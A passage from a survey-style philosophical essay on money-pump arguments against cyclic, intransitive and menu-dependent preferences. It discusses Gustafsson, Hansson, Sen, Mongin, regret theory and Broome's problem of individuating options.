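The premise is much weaker than the 10-cent rule in the stamp shop, because the loss can be of any size and doesn't have to be money. Gustafsson remarks that freely losing money isn't irrational if you don't care about having more of it. A souring can be a loss of anything the person cares about. The collector who puts money first is therefore less safe than she seems. She won't give up a cent for a nicer stamp, but perhaps she would give up the better-looking of two envelopes, because she cares about envelopes less than stamps. The dealer could then take envelopes from her instead of money. She would be safe from him only if everything she cared about mattered to her at least as much as the difference between two stamps.

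If the agent cares only about things that come in whole units, Gustafsson instead uses a lottery in which she only risks a loss. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* objects that the lottery might not exist either. To run it, the dealer needs a physical process with the right probability, and no process has a probability as small as one divided by Graham's number, an integer too large to write out. So an agent could have cyclic preferences that are each too weak for anyone to charge for. In the discussion, someone suggests that a one-in-a-billion chance of paying a dollar is small enough for practical purposes, and the reply is that only the agent can decide what she prefers.

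Physical limits affect how much a real dealer could collect, but they matter less for Gustafsson's argument, which concerns what would happen in possible situations and treats soured prospects as mere possibilities. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* describes what follows as "probably nothing", since the imagined agent would be almost indistinguishable from one indifferent among all three options. It would differ in taking A over B every time, and it would gladly trade in a circle for free.

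### Preferences she hasn't worked out yet

Whether the collector's preferences coexist depends partly on what a preference is. If having one requires having already ranked two things, she has no preference between (b, 20) and (c, 10) until the dealer makes his offer. But if a preference is a disposition to rank two things a certain way if she compared them, as Gustafsson holds, she may have had one when she walked in.

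Gustafsson uses this account to answer an objection close to Hansson's, although he raises it while discussing how people might avoid money pumps by making plans. The objection is that there are many prospects a person has never considered, so she may rationally have a preferential gap between two of them and replace it with a preference or indifference once she has to choose. He replies that she doesn't have a gap just because she hasn't compared them. She has a gap if she would rank neither at least as high as the other even after comparing them. On this view, the effort of comparing stamps and payments explains why the collector hasn't worked out her ranking, but it doesn't show that she has no preferences to discover.

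This doesn't fully answer Hansson. A dry match would light if you struck it and would go soggy if you soaked it, but it won't light after soaking. Similarly, the collector might be disposed to prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a when she compares each pair, while each comparison makes her drop the result of the one before. She would have all three dispositions at once without ever having all three rankings in mind. She is irrational if cyclic dispositions are enough for irrationality, but she might never be if it requires a conflict among the attitudes she has in mind at one time.

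But a dealer can make the collector consider all the alternatives together. In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump, he announces every offer before making the first one. If he charged her a cent, she would know from the start that her only alternatives were (a, 0), (a, 1), (b, 0) and (c, 0), and that only (a, 1) included a payment. She can follow Hansson's advice and consider the whole situation before acting. If she still prefers a to b, b to c and c to a when all of them are free, and prefers (a, 1) to (b, 0), her preferences do coexist, and she pays.

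### Changing her mind to escape

Perhaps thinking about the whole situation would lead the collector to change one of her preferences. Gustafsson considers this kind of escape as a form of resolute choice, again without connecting it to Hansson. The collector plans to keep stamp a and revises her preferences so that she wants to carry out the plan. She then turns down every offer and keeps a and all her money. As with the professor, Gustafsson replies that if she needs different preferences to escape, the original ones still seem irrational.

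He adds that if she can revise her preferences when the dealer announces his offers, the decision tree should include that option. The original problem didn't include it, so she has escaped a different problem. Even when she has the option, revising her preferences may have drawbacks. If they are serious enough, she will keep her preferences, and the dealer can pump her as before.

Hansson thinks that comparing options takes effort. If the collector would need a whole evening to sort out her views on stamps, it might be sensible to pay the dealer a few cents instead. Hansson could say that she may therefore keep her cyclic preferences, since they do her little harm in ordinary life and would be tedious to fix. But Gustafsson isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences lose people money, so he could agree that paying the dealer might be sensible and still say that something is wrong with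 her preferences.

People often revise preferences that weren't irrational. A hiker who prefers the ridge path to the valley path may change her mind when she hears that a storm is coming, because she has learned something about the ridge. The collector has learned only that somebody will charge her for exchanging the stamps, so if she had good grounds for preferring c to a, she still has them.

The most plausible defence of her is that her preferences were quick judgments, good enough for ordinary shopping, and that she corrected them when there was more at stake. This fits Hansson's remarks about the effort of comparing things. But it makes her rational only in the sense that she had better uses for her time than examining her preferences. A defender of the money-pump argument could accept that and still think that a fully considered ranking of the stamps would have no cycle.

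### Choosing one stamp out of three

Hansson's requirement that preferences over a set should guide choice from that set also raises a problem for the collector when no money is involved. Hansson describes her original preference relation as ranking all three stamps. Suppose the dealer offers her one of a, b and c for free. She has no series of trades to foresee and no composite alternatives to compare, but whichever stamp she considers, she prefers another, so her preferences don't guide her choice.

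Gustafsson made a similar argument in 2013, though not one directed at Hansson, judging from Levy's account. It replaces the series of trades with a single choice among Mr. S.'s three jobs. On this view, losing money to the department head is only a vivid illustration of a fault that was already there. Levy compares this to the philosopher David Lewis's view of people who accept sets of bets that are bound to lose. Lewis thought the trouble with such people was that they had contradictory opinions about what the same transaction was worth, not that they might meet a crafty bookmaker, since they could refuse to do business with him.

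Levy rejects the argument from a single choice, and his objection gives Hansson a possible reply, although Levy doesn't mention Hansson either. Gustafsson had said we don't need to know which of the three jobs Mr. S. would choose, because we can stipulate that he has to choose one. Levy replies that this guarantees only that he will take a job, not that he will prefer another to it. As with the three cups of coffee, his preferences between two jobs may not apply when all three are available, and he could then decide by thinking about the three together or pick at random. Levy says the argument tacitly relies on the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that if someone ever chooses x over y, she never chooses y when x is also available. He doubts that having preferences commits anyone to this.

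If Hansson used this defense, he would have to give up his description of the collector. If her preference between any two stamps lapses whenever the third is available, she has three separate rankings of two stamps each, none of which contains a cycle, instead of one cyclic relation over all three. This would protect her by denying that her preferences are cyclic, but Hansson wanted to show that she could live with cyclic preferences. He could instead give her a special rule for choosing from sets where her preferences are cyclic, but she would then need the rule because her preferences alone don't guide her.

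Levy claims only that neither the single choice nor the series of trades has shown what is wrong with cyclic preferences. He doesn't conclude that they are rational, and he allows that someone might choose happily from all three options and still be irrational.

### Intransitive preferences without a cycle

The coffee drinker who cares only about taste is harder to exploit. Let a, b and c now be cups with three lumps of sugar, two lumps and one lump. She is indifferent between a and b and between b and c, but prefers a to c. Her preferences contain no cycle, so a dealer who wants to pump her has to construct one from new alternatives, and Hansson's question arises even before the first offer.

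Gustafsson gives a method that uses small charges. Suppose the drinker would pay more than two cents to have three lumps instead of one. The dealer offers her three cups: three lumps for two cents, one lump for free, and two lumps for one cent. She prefers three lumps for two cents to one lump for free, because the better taste is worth more than two cents to her. She prefers one lump for free to two lumps for one cent, because she can't taste the difference and the free cup is cheaper. She prefers two lumps for one cent to three lumps for two cents for the same reason: she can't taste the difference, and the cup with two lumps is cheaper. Her preferences over these cups are therefore cyclic, so the dealer can use the upfront pump.

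This method assumes that if a person is indifferent between two things, a small charge for one always makes her prefer the other. Gustafsson concedes that this is a special case of transitivity, so the method partly assumes what he wants to prove. Someone who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston might still be indifferent if the trip to Boston cost a dollar, although she would prefer to have it for free. He answers that her indifference would then behave like a preferential gap, and he has another money pump for people with such gaps. The problem is less pressing for the coffee drinker, because she cares about taste and money, and it would be odd for her to pay for a difference she can't taste.

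The philosopher G. F. Schumm tried a different method in 1987, with nine objects that a person ranks along three dimensions. To see how this can work, suppose that the drinker has the same preferences about sugar in her coffee, her tea and her cocoa. The dealer prepares three trays, each with one cup of each drink:

- On the first tray, the coffee has three lumps, the tea two and the cocoa one.
- On the second, the coffee has two, the tea one and the cocoa three.
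- On the third, the coffee has one, the tea three and the cocoa two.

She prefers the second tray to the first, because the cocoa is noticeably better and she can't tell the coffees or the teas apart. She prefers the third to the second because of the tea, and the first to the third because of the coffee. Her preferences over trays are therefore cyclic, but the dealer needs a customer who is intransitive in the same way about three different things. According to Mongin's *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012), Hansson made this objection to Schumm in 1993, and Gustafsson repeated it in 2010.

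### Three lotteries

Gustafsson's solution is to use three events where Schumm used three dimensions, so that the drinker only needs to be intransitive about coffee. The dealer might spin a wheel with a red, a blue and a green section, and offer her lotteries in which the colour determines which cup she gets:

| Lottery | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | a | b | c |
| L₂ | b | c | a |
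| L₃ | c | a | b |

If the wheel stops on red or blue, she is indifferent between the cups that L₁ and L₂ give her. If it stops on green, L₂ is better because it gives her three lumps and L₁ gives her one. Similarly, L₃ is better than L₂ on blue and as good on the other colours, and L₁ is better than L₃ on red and as good on the others.

Gustafsson then assumes a dominance principle. You should prefer one lottery to another if its outcome is at least as preferred in every event and strictly preferred in an event that has some chance of happening. So L₃ ≻ L₂ ≻ L₁ ≻ L₃, and the dealer can pump her.

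The drinker ranked cups, not lotteries, so the dealer has enlarged the domain again. But the dominance principle requires little from her beyond her existing preferences. To reject it here, she would have to not prefer L₂ to L₁ even though she sees that L₂ can't turn out worse for her and may turn out better. The usual counterexamples to transitivity, such as the trips to Austin and Boston, give her no reason to do this. Mongin points out that the only dominance principle everybody accepts is a weaker one, which applies only when one lottery is better in every event. It doesn't apply to this table, where any two lotteries tie on two of the three colours. But he thinks the known objections to the stronger principle concern games between several players and don't seem to affect the argument.

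### Tastes that depend on the event

Mongin's own objections are about whether a suitable set of lotteries always exists. The milder one is that the dealer can't control how likely the drinker thinks each colour is. He can tell her how the wheel works, but she may not believe him. If she is sure that the wheel won't stop on red, she no longer has a reason to prefer L₁ to L₃, and the cycle breaks.

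Mongin says this leaves her with a well-behaved ordering, L₃ ≻ L₂ ≻ L₁, but that doesn't seem to follow. On blue and green, L₁ and L₃ give her cups she is indifferent between, so if she rules out red, she should presumably be indifferent between the two lotteries. She would then prefer L₃ to L₂ and L₂ to L₁ without preferring L₃ to L₁, so her preferences would still be intransitive. The objection also no longer applies if she thinks each colour is possible, as she surely could.

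The more serious objection is that her tastes may depend on which event occurs. Mongin first imagines someone superstitious about colours, then gives a more realistic case. A rock climber is choosing among three climbs for next year: Mont Blanc at 4,810 metres (a), Monte Rosa at 4,633 (b) and Gran Paradiso at 4,061 (c). He doesn't know how fit he will be. If his fitness is excellent, he will find all three equally dull, and if it is mediocre, equally horrendous. If it is fair, he will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but be indifferent between either of them and Monte Rosa, because he can tell two climbs apart only if they differ enough.

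If the colours in the table are replaced with excellent, mediocre and fair fitness, L₂ is still better than L₁, because it gives the climber Mont Blanc instead of Gran Paradiso if his fitness is fair. But he is now indifferent between L₂ and L₃ and between L₃ and L₁, so he has the same intransitive pattern as before and no cycle. Rearranging the climbs in the table won't produce a cycle, because Mongin shows that the argument needs at least three strict preferences across the events, and the climber has only one.

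The climber told us without qualification that he preferred Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso, but his tastes may still depend on the event. Mongin suggests two ways to understand him that are both compatible with this. He may have been assuming that his fitness would be fair, as Bill made an assumption when he said that he preferred to wear a tie. Or he may have been averaging over the ways his fitness could turn out.

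Mongin thinks it won't help the dealer to go back to the coloured wheel, even though the climber doesn't care about colours. The climber is still uncertain about his fitness, so there are nine cases, one for each combination of fitness and colour. "Red" covers three of them, and his preferences aren't the same in all three, so he has no definite preferences given red.

But the dealer can apply the dominance principle to the nine cases directly. When the colours determine which climb he gets, the climber is indifferent between L₁ and L₂ in eight cases. In the ninth, where the wheel stops on green and his fitness is fair, L₂ gives him Mont Blanc and L₁ gives him Gran Paradiso. So he should prefer L₂, as long as he thinks that this case is possible. Likewise, he should prefer L₃ to L₂ because of the case with blue and fair fitness, and L₁ to L₃ because of the case with red and fair fitness,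 which brings back the cycle. He now has a strict preference in three of the nine cases, which satisfies the condition that Mongin calls both necessary and sufficient.

So the objection doesn't protect the climber from a dealer with a wheel. It would protect someone whose tastes changed with the colour so that he had a strict preference on only one or two colours. Mongin concludes that the argument is valid but limited in scope, which may be right for such people. But the dealer could try dice or a pack of cards instead, and he needs only one device whose results don't affect what the person wants.

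## Can the ranking of two options depend on what else is on offer?

Someone who prefers soup to salad usually prefers it whether or not the restaurant also serves fish. Her ranking needs a domain, as Hansson says, but it doesn't change with the menu. A much stronger claim is that a rational person might prefer soup to salad when the restaurant serves only those two, but salad to soup when it also serves fish. Her preferences would then be menu-dependent. Instead of one relation ≿, she would have one for each menu, and two of these could rank the same two dishes differently.

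Whether menu dependence can be rational is controversial, and the question matters for the money pump because the dealer relies on the agent's preferences between pairs of options. If a third option can change how the agent ranks the other two, those preferences may not predict her choice when all three are available.

### Contraction and expansion

Theorists usually exclude menu dependence by putting conditions on the choice function C, which assigns to each menu the options a person may choose from it. The economist Amartya Sen's names for two of the most basic are:

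- basic contraction consistency: if x is in C(T), and S is a smaller menu that still contains x, then x is in C(S);
- basic expansion consistency: if x is in C(S) and in C(T), then x is in C(S ∪ T), where S ∪ T is the two menus combined.

Contraction consistency requires that if someone would take the apple from a bowl with an apple, a pear and an orange, she may still take it when the orange is gone. Expansion consistency requires that if she may take the apple when the only alternative is the pear, and also when the only alternative is the orange, she may take it when all three are available.

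Together, the two conditions mean that her choices from pairs determine her choices from every finite menu. She may choose an option from a menu exactly when it doesn't lose to any other option there in a pairwise comparison. If she may choose x from the menu, then by contraction she may choose it from every pair made up of x and another option on the menu. Conversely, if she may choose x from each of these pairs, then by expansion she may choose it from the whole menu, which combines them. This result doesn't require transitivity, and the coffee drinker who cares only about taste satisfies both conditions.

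The original coffee drinker, whose preferences form a cycle, violates contraction consistency if she chooses any of the three cups, because there is a pair from which she would reject that cup. One could reply that her preferences between two cups no longer apply when all three are available, but this defence works only if menu dependence can be rational.

### The second-largest slice

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that we can't tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Choices don't assert anything, so they can't contradict each other the way statements can. Taking x from one menu and y from another is inconsistent only given some view of what the person was trying to do.

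One of his examples is a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. She takes the small slice when the only other slice is medium, but the medium slice when there is also a large one. This violates contraction consistency, because she rejects the medium slice once the large one is gone. It also violates expansion consistency, because she takes the small slice over either the medium or the large one alone, but not when all three are available. Her choices are not odd, though, since she wants as much cake as she can have without seeming greedy.

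Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, identified the conditions that characterise the choices of a slightly less strict guest, who avoids the largest slice only when there is just one of that size. If the plate holds a small slice and two equal medium ones, she takes a medium one.

Satisfying the conditions doesn't make a person rational either. Someone who wants as much cake as possible but always takes the smallest slice never gets what she wants. She still satisfies both conditions, because her choices fit a fixed ranking that puts smaller slices above larger ones.

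Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish cases like the cake, where the person's criterion refers to the menu, from cases where the menu only gives her information. They take another example of a menu-dependent criterion from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. An arbitrator considers how far each party falls short of the most she could have got. Suppose two people can divide ten units of benefit in any way, and he gives them five each, so that each is five short of her maximum. He then learns that the first person can't receive more than five. The same division would now give her the maximum and leave the other person five short. If he wants equal shortfalls, he should give the first person 2.5 and the second 7.5, so he no longer chooses the original division even though it is still possible.

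In one of Sen's examples, an added option conveys information. A woman agrees to have coffee with a man she has just met, but when he adds that they could also smoke marijuana, she goes home instead. His second suggestion changes only what she knows about him. We can state her criterion, that she doesn't want to spend time with drug users, without mentioning any menu.

Sometimes even the menu isn't enough to explain a choice. Jullien (2013), in *Intentional apple-choice behaviors*, imagines a dinner guest who won't take the last apple from a plate but accepts it if the host hands it to him. In both cases his options are an apple or nothing, so no function from menus to choices can describe his behavior. One might reply that an apple from the host is a different option from an apple off the plate. In a passage Jullien quotes, Sen rejected a similar reply about menus because it would make the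 descriptions of the options change with the menu.

Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, separates the claim in Sen's 1993 paper that every formal condition on choice has exceptions from the claim that such a condition is binding only given assumptions about the person's preferences. Baccelli thinks Sen's examples support the second claim better than the first. In an example Sen published later, a liberal reader in an authoritarian country reads the official newspaper when a dissident one is also available, but reads nothing when it isn't, because he doesn't want the government to choose for him. A similar person in the 1993 paper fasts only when there is enough food for him to refuse. Baccelli argues that such people really care about which menu they face, and that their choices among menus needn't violate contraction consistency.

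Sen's argument does not by itself defeat the money-pump argument. If the coffee drinker's choices only violated a formal condition, Sen could ask why she should satisfy it. But Gustafsson's complaint is that she knowingly pays for something she could have kept for free, and this appeals to something she cares about. A defender of the money-pump argument can therefore accept Sen's view, but has to look at what a person wants before deciding that her menu-dependent preferences make her exploitable.

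### Three dinners in a strange city

In Luce and Raiffa's best-known example, a diner who has ordered fish instead of steak hears that the restaurant also serves frog's legs and snails, and changes his order to steak. In his experience only good restaurants serve those dishes, and he trusts only a good restaurant to cook steak.

Kirchsteiger and Puppe (1996), in *Intransitive Choices Based on Transitive Preferences*, turn this example into a cycle. A woman eats at a different restaurant on each of three evenings:

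- The first has salmon and steak. She takes the salmon, because the place looks modest and the steak might be bad.
- The second has frog's legs and salmon. She takes the frog's legs.
- The third has frog's legs and steak. She takes the steak, because frog's legs suggest a good kitchen.

The diner has chosen salmon over steak, frog's legs over salmon, and steak over frog's legs. But her preferences, from best to worst, are good steak, frog's legs, salmon, bad steak, and this ranking is transitive. The cycle appears because an observer who records only the names of the dishes counts good steak and bad steak as the same option. Kirchsteiger and Puppe think the observer can't easily avoid this, because he has to list the alternatives before he sees her choices. Her choices depend on how good she believes the steak is, and the two steaks might in fact be equally good.

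Kirchsteiger and Puppe also prove a general result. Suppose there are three options, x, y and z, whose quality is uncertain, so that any of the six strict rankings of them might be the right one for her. When she sees a pair, she gives each ranking a probability, which may depend on the pair. They assume that she follows a definite rule based on these probabilities, and that she takes an option if she is certain that she prefers it. Every such rule produces a cycle for some beliefs, even if her beliefs can differ only by an arbitrarily small amount from one pair to the next.

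For example, suppose an agent takes whichever option she thinks she is more likely to prefer. She is sure that the right ranking, from best to worst, is either x, y, z or z, y, x. She gives the first ranking a probability of 51% when she sees x and y, 51% when she sees y and z, and 49% when she sees x and z. So she takes x over y, y over z, and z over x.

The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous functions, to show that there are beliefs at which she is on the point of switching both between x and y and between y and z. With these beliefs, she will take either z or x from the remaining pair. If she takes z, a tiny change in her beliefs about the other two pairs creates a cycle by making her take x over y and y over z. If she takes x, a tiny change in the other direction creates a cycle by making her take y over x and z over y.

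Kirchsteiger and Puppe make two further assumptions. The agent chooses an option if she is nearly certain that she prefers it, and she never switches away from an option because it has become more likely to be the better one. They show that the beliefs that produce cycles then fill a region with positive volume, so cycles aren't confined to a few special cases.

They claim more in their abstract, that cyclic choices will necessarily be observed. The theorem shows that some beliefs produce a cycle, but not that a given person has them. If the menu hardly affects her beliefs, she can cycle only if she is already close to switching on more than one pair. If she had given the first ranking about 90% in every case, a change of one or two percentage points would have made no difference. And if she maximises expected utility, tiny differences in belief can produce a cycle only among options she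 is nearly indifferent between, so a dealer couldn't charge her much.

The same mathematics applies to groups. Suppose that a different sample of people chooses from each pair of options. The share who rank the options x, y, z from best to worst is 51% in the sample choosing between x and y, 51% in the one choosing between y and z, and 49% in the one choosing between x and z. Everyone else ranks them in the reverse order. Majorities then choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, although nobody has cyclic preferences and the samples are almost identical.

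### Regret

A person's choices can also depend on the menu when she knows exactly what each option would give her in every circumstance. In regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden put forward in 1982, people compare what they get with what they would have got by choosing differently. Let Ψ(a, b) be the value of receiving a when the rejected option would have given b, with Ψ(b, a) = −Ψ(a, b). If state i has probability pᵢ, and options A and B pay aᵢ and bᵢ in that state, then she prefers A to B when

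Σ pᵢ Ψ(aᵢ, bᵢ) > 0.

If Ψ(a, b) is the difference in utility between a and b, regret theory reduces to expected utility theory and preferences don't form cycles. Regret theorists usually assume that large differences count disproportionately more, so that if a is better than b and b is better than c, Ψ(a, c) is greater than Ψ(a, b) + Ψ(b, c).

Consider three gambles whose payments depend on which of three equally likely states occurs:

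| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 | $1 | $2 |
| B | $2 | $3 | $1 |
| C | $1 | $2 | $3 |

Suppose that the first dollar of an advantage counts at face value and anything beyond it counts double. An advantage of $1 then counts as 1, and an advantage of $2 counts as 3. Since the states are equally likely, we can just add up the scores:

- B against A: −1 + 3 − 1 = 1
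- C against B: −1 − 1 + 3 = 1
- A against C: 3 − 1 − 1 = 1

So she prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Each gamble gives her the same chances of $1, $2 and $3, and she would be indifferent between any two if a $2 advantage counted exactly twice as much as a $1 advantage. Her preferences form a cycle because she gives one $2 advantage more weight than two $1 advantages.

When all three gambles are on offer, she favours none of them, because each beats one of the others by 1 and loses to the other by 1. We get the same result if she compares each gamble with the best payment available in each state. Whichever she picks, she gets the best payment in one state, $1 less than the best in another and $2 less in the third, for a total regret of 4. She may therefore take any of the three. In Rabinowicz's terms the cycle is benign, but it still violates contraction consistency, since she may take A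 when all three are on offer but not when only A and B are.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1989), in *Preference Reversal*, consider whether cycles like this explain a well-known experimental pattern, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Suppose a woman chooses a safe bet over a risky one, but values the safe bet at $4 and the risky one at $6. If we take these prices at face value, she prefers the risky bet to $5, $5 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the risky one. The usual explanation is that people process the question differently when they have to name a price. In that case she might not choose $5 over the safe bet if offered both, and there may be no cycle. Loomes and colleagues designed experiments to distinguish the two explanations.

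### Can a dealer pump her?

Suppose she holds A, and a dealer offers her B for a cent, then C for another cent, then A for a third. If she treats each offer as a choice between two gambles, she ends up with A again, three cents poorer.

Regret theorists reply that her preferences between pairs don't apply when three gambles are feasible. Loomes and Sugden's *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* extended the theory to larger menus and showed that a person with cyclic pairwise preferences need not trade for ever, and that no one can pump her into bankruptcy. Sugden's *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (1993) stated explicitly in its axioms that a preference between two acts depends on the other acts in the decision problem. On this view, she prefers B to A only when no other gamble is available, so she has no reason to pay for B if the dealer also makes C available.

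But she can avoid bankruptcy and still pay once for something she could have kept for free, which is enough for Gustafsson's argument. It is also doubtful that three gambles are still feasible when she reaches the last trade. Suppose the dealer uses Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's upfront pump, with the gambles ordered to suit her cycle. She can pay a cent and keep A. If she refuses, she can swap A for C. If she refuses that too, she can swap A for B or keep it. Accepting any offer ends the meeting.

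At the last offer only A and B are left, so her pairwise preference applies and she takes B. At the second offer she therefore gets C if she accepts and B if she refuses. She prefers C, so she would accept. At the first offer she gets A minus a cent if she accepts and C if she refuses. She prefers A minus a cent, so she pays. With the scores above, she would pay up to 16 cents.

Regret is about what would have happened if she had chosen differently. Once she has predicted her later choices, each offer gives her only two possible outcomes, so it seems natural to compare just those two. A regret theorist could insist that options she has already turned down still count, so that C matters even at the last offer. She would then have no preference between A and B, and the dealer couldn't count on her taking B.

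Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) also mention that she is vulnerable to agenda manipulation as well as to losing money. If she has to choose between two of the gambles and then between the winner and the third, she will always finish with the one that enters last, so whoever sets the order decides which gamble she gets.

### Adding an option and taking it away

A dealer can also try to exploit menu dependence directly. Suppose a woman chooses x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}, and in each case would pay a cent to get the one she prefers. She starts with x. The dealer offers z as well as y, and she pays a cent to swap x for y. He withdraws z, and she pays another cent to swap y for x. She is back to x with two cents less. The dealer still has z, because she never chooses it, so he can offer it again and repeat the trades.

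Neither of her rankings contains a cycle. She ranks x above y on the small menu, and on the large one she might rank y first, x second and z last. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, say that a ranking avoids a money pump if and only if it has no cycles that include a strict preference. That holds for a ranking that stays the same between trades, but hers changes with the menu.

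This pump doesn't seem to be standard in the literature, perhaps because foresight stops it so easily. The dealer relies on her overlooking that he will take z away. If she knows that he will, and that she will then pay to get x back, she can see that she will end up with x either way, but two cents poorer if she swaps, so her preferences give her no reason to swap. A money-pump argument requires that the victim know the whole decision problem in advance, so this scheme doesn't yet qualify.

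Even without foresight, she may have no reason to swap back. In a version of Sen's example that Baccelli discusses, a guest would accept tea with a vague acquaintance, but declines when the acquaintance also offers cocaine. If the acquaintance then puts the cocaine away, the guest still knows what kind of company he would be in. Baccelli therefore doubts that such cases violate contraction consistency. If the guest sees the larger menu first, he declines both times, and a choice function does not represent the order in which the menus appear.

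The woman in the strange city avoids this objection because she visits three restaurants, and she can't judge the kitchen at one by the frog's legs at another. But a dealer has to sell her the same dishes again, so he must work in a single restaurant. Once she has heard about the frog's legs, she will order steak, and she will stick with it even if the frog's legs run out. The waiter could change her mind by claiming that they were a misprint, but then she would lose money because he deceived her.

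The guest who takes the second-largest slice is slightly more vulnerable to a money pump. When a large slice appears, she pays to exchange her small slice for the medium one. The host then removes the large slice, which leaves her holding the largest one. If her rule is only about which slice to take, she has already followed it and can keep the medium slice. She will pay to swap back only if she minds having the largest slice, however she came to have it.

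Neither manners nor new information from the menu affects the choice of the woman with the three gambles. Suppose the dealer adds 10 cents to whatever A pays. In a choice between A and B, she still prefers B, now by 0.4. When C is also on offer and she compares each gamble with the best payment in each state, her total regret is 3.7 for A and 4.2 for either of the others, so she takes A. If she doesn't foresee the trades, the dealer can charge her two cents to swap B for A when he adds C, and two cents to swap back when he removes it.

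He can even make her pay if she sees everything coming, by adapting the upfront pump. She holds B, and he tells her in advance what he will offer:

1. She can pay two cents and keep B. If she does, the meeting is over.
2. If she refuses, he brings out A (with the bonus) and C. She can swap B for either at no charge, or keep B for free.

At the second offer she would have three gambles to choose from, so she would take A. Accepting the first offer therefore gets her B minus two cents, and refusing it gets her A. Between those two, she prefers B minus two cents, so she accepts. She has then paid two cents for B, which she could have kept for free by refusing every swap. Accepting the first offer ends the meeting, so the dealer doesn't need her to trust herself to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

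The same scheme wouldn't work on the guest with the cake. Suppose she has the small slice and can pay a cent to keep it, or wait until the host brings a medium and a large one. She knows that if she waits she will take the medium slice. She prefers a small slice to a medium one only when taking the medium one would look greedy, and with a large slice on the plate it wouldn't. So she is happy to wait rather than pay.

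The woman with the gambles could escape too if she counted C as on offer from the start. She would then be choosing among all the gambles at once, and she would refuse to pay and would take A at the second offer. But this requires her to let C affect her first choice, even though she knows she will never take C.

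## Can any cycle be removed by describing the options more finely?

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes a traveller, Maurice, whose preferences seem to form a cycle. Given two options at a time, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. When someone points out the cycle, he replies that he has four options in mind, because he counts staying at home as two. Staying at home after turning down mountaineering would make him look like a coward, but staying at home after turning down Rome would not.

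Let Hᵣ be staying at home when the alternative is Rome, and Hₘ staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. With R for Rome and M for mountaineering, Maurice's preferences are:

Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ

This ranking has no cycle. There seemed to be one only because "home" referred to both his favourite and his least favourite option. The ranking also doesn't depend on the menu, since it stays the same whatever is on offer.

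The same method works for the woman with the three gambles, whose cycle came from comparing what she won with what she could have won. David Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) explores the idea that expected utility theory only seems to fail in such cases because the outcomes are described only by the money won. Winning $1 after turning down $3 may be worse than winning $1 after turning down $2. If we include the regret in the outcomes, A chosen over B is a different gamble from A chosen over C.

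### If every difference counts

Broome saw that this method could be used to excuse anything. Take someone who chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, for whatever reason or for none. We can add to each option the alternative it was up against, and write her preferences like this:

- A-against-B ≻ B-against-A
- B-against-C ≻ C-against-B
- C-against-A ≻ A-against-C

These three preferences involve six options, and no option appears twice. Transitivity only constrains preferences that have an option in common, so she can't violate it. She has a utility function, which gives 1 to each option she chose and 0 to each one she rejected. If she changes her mind next week, we can add the date to the descriptions. Broome calls this the emptiness problem, because transitivity no longer excludes any behaviour.

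Describing options more finely can also remove apparent inconsistencies other than cycles. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the same two programmes are described by the number of deaths, most people prefer the gamble to 400 certain deaths. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, points out that these preferences are inconsistent only if being saved and not dying are the same outcome.

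Broome used the emptiness problem against followers of David Hume. Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think no preferences are irrational, even in combination, from moderate ones, who think no single preference is irrational but some combinations are, such as cyclic ones. He argues that the moderate position is unstable. Transitivity has content only if there are limits on how finely people may describe their options or on what they may prefer, and he thinks any such limit makes some single preferences irrational.

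### What may Maurice care about?

Broome suggests two possible limits. We could count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls a difference like this a justifier. Or we could allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes when there is no justifier.

In Maurice's case, both limits have the same effect. Suppose it were irrational to care about looking like a coward. If Hᵣ and Hₘ are the same outcome, the original cycle returns. If they are different outcomes but he has to be indifferent between them, his ranking is still irrational, because Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ implies Hᵣ ≻ Hₘ by transitivity. So the finer description helps him only if it is rational to prefer one way of staying at home to the other. Most people would probably accept looking like a coward as a reason for that preference, but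 they might not accept that the name of the alternative began with an R.

Gustafsson adopts a similar limit, the principle of individuation by rational indifference. On this principle, two final outcomes should be treated as the same if and only if one is rationally required to be indifferent between them.

One objection is that this principle conflicts with the logic of identity. Suppose a coffee drinker has to be indifferent between two cups if she can't taste the difference. Then one lump of sugar is the same outcome as two, and two lumps are the same outcome as three, but one lump is not the same outcome as three. Gustafsson replies that she can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one lump tastes different from three and two lumps don't. So they are different outcomes, and she doesn't have to be indifferent between them. This saves the principle, but only by allowing her to prefer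 one of two cups that taste the same to her, which seems odd if taste is all she cares about.

Gustafsson needs the principle to defend the upfront pump against a professor who would rather have B than pay $20 for A, which she could have kept for free. He replies that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money-pumped. She can predict at the first offer that she won't keep A for free, so she should treat the lost chance as a sunk cost. But she loses the chance only because of what she would do later, and it isn't obviously irrational for her to mind that.

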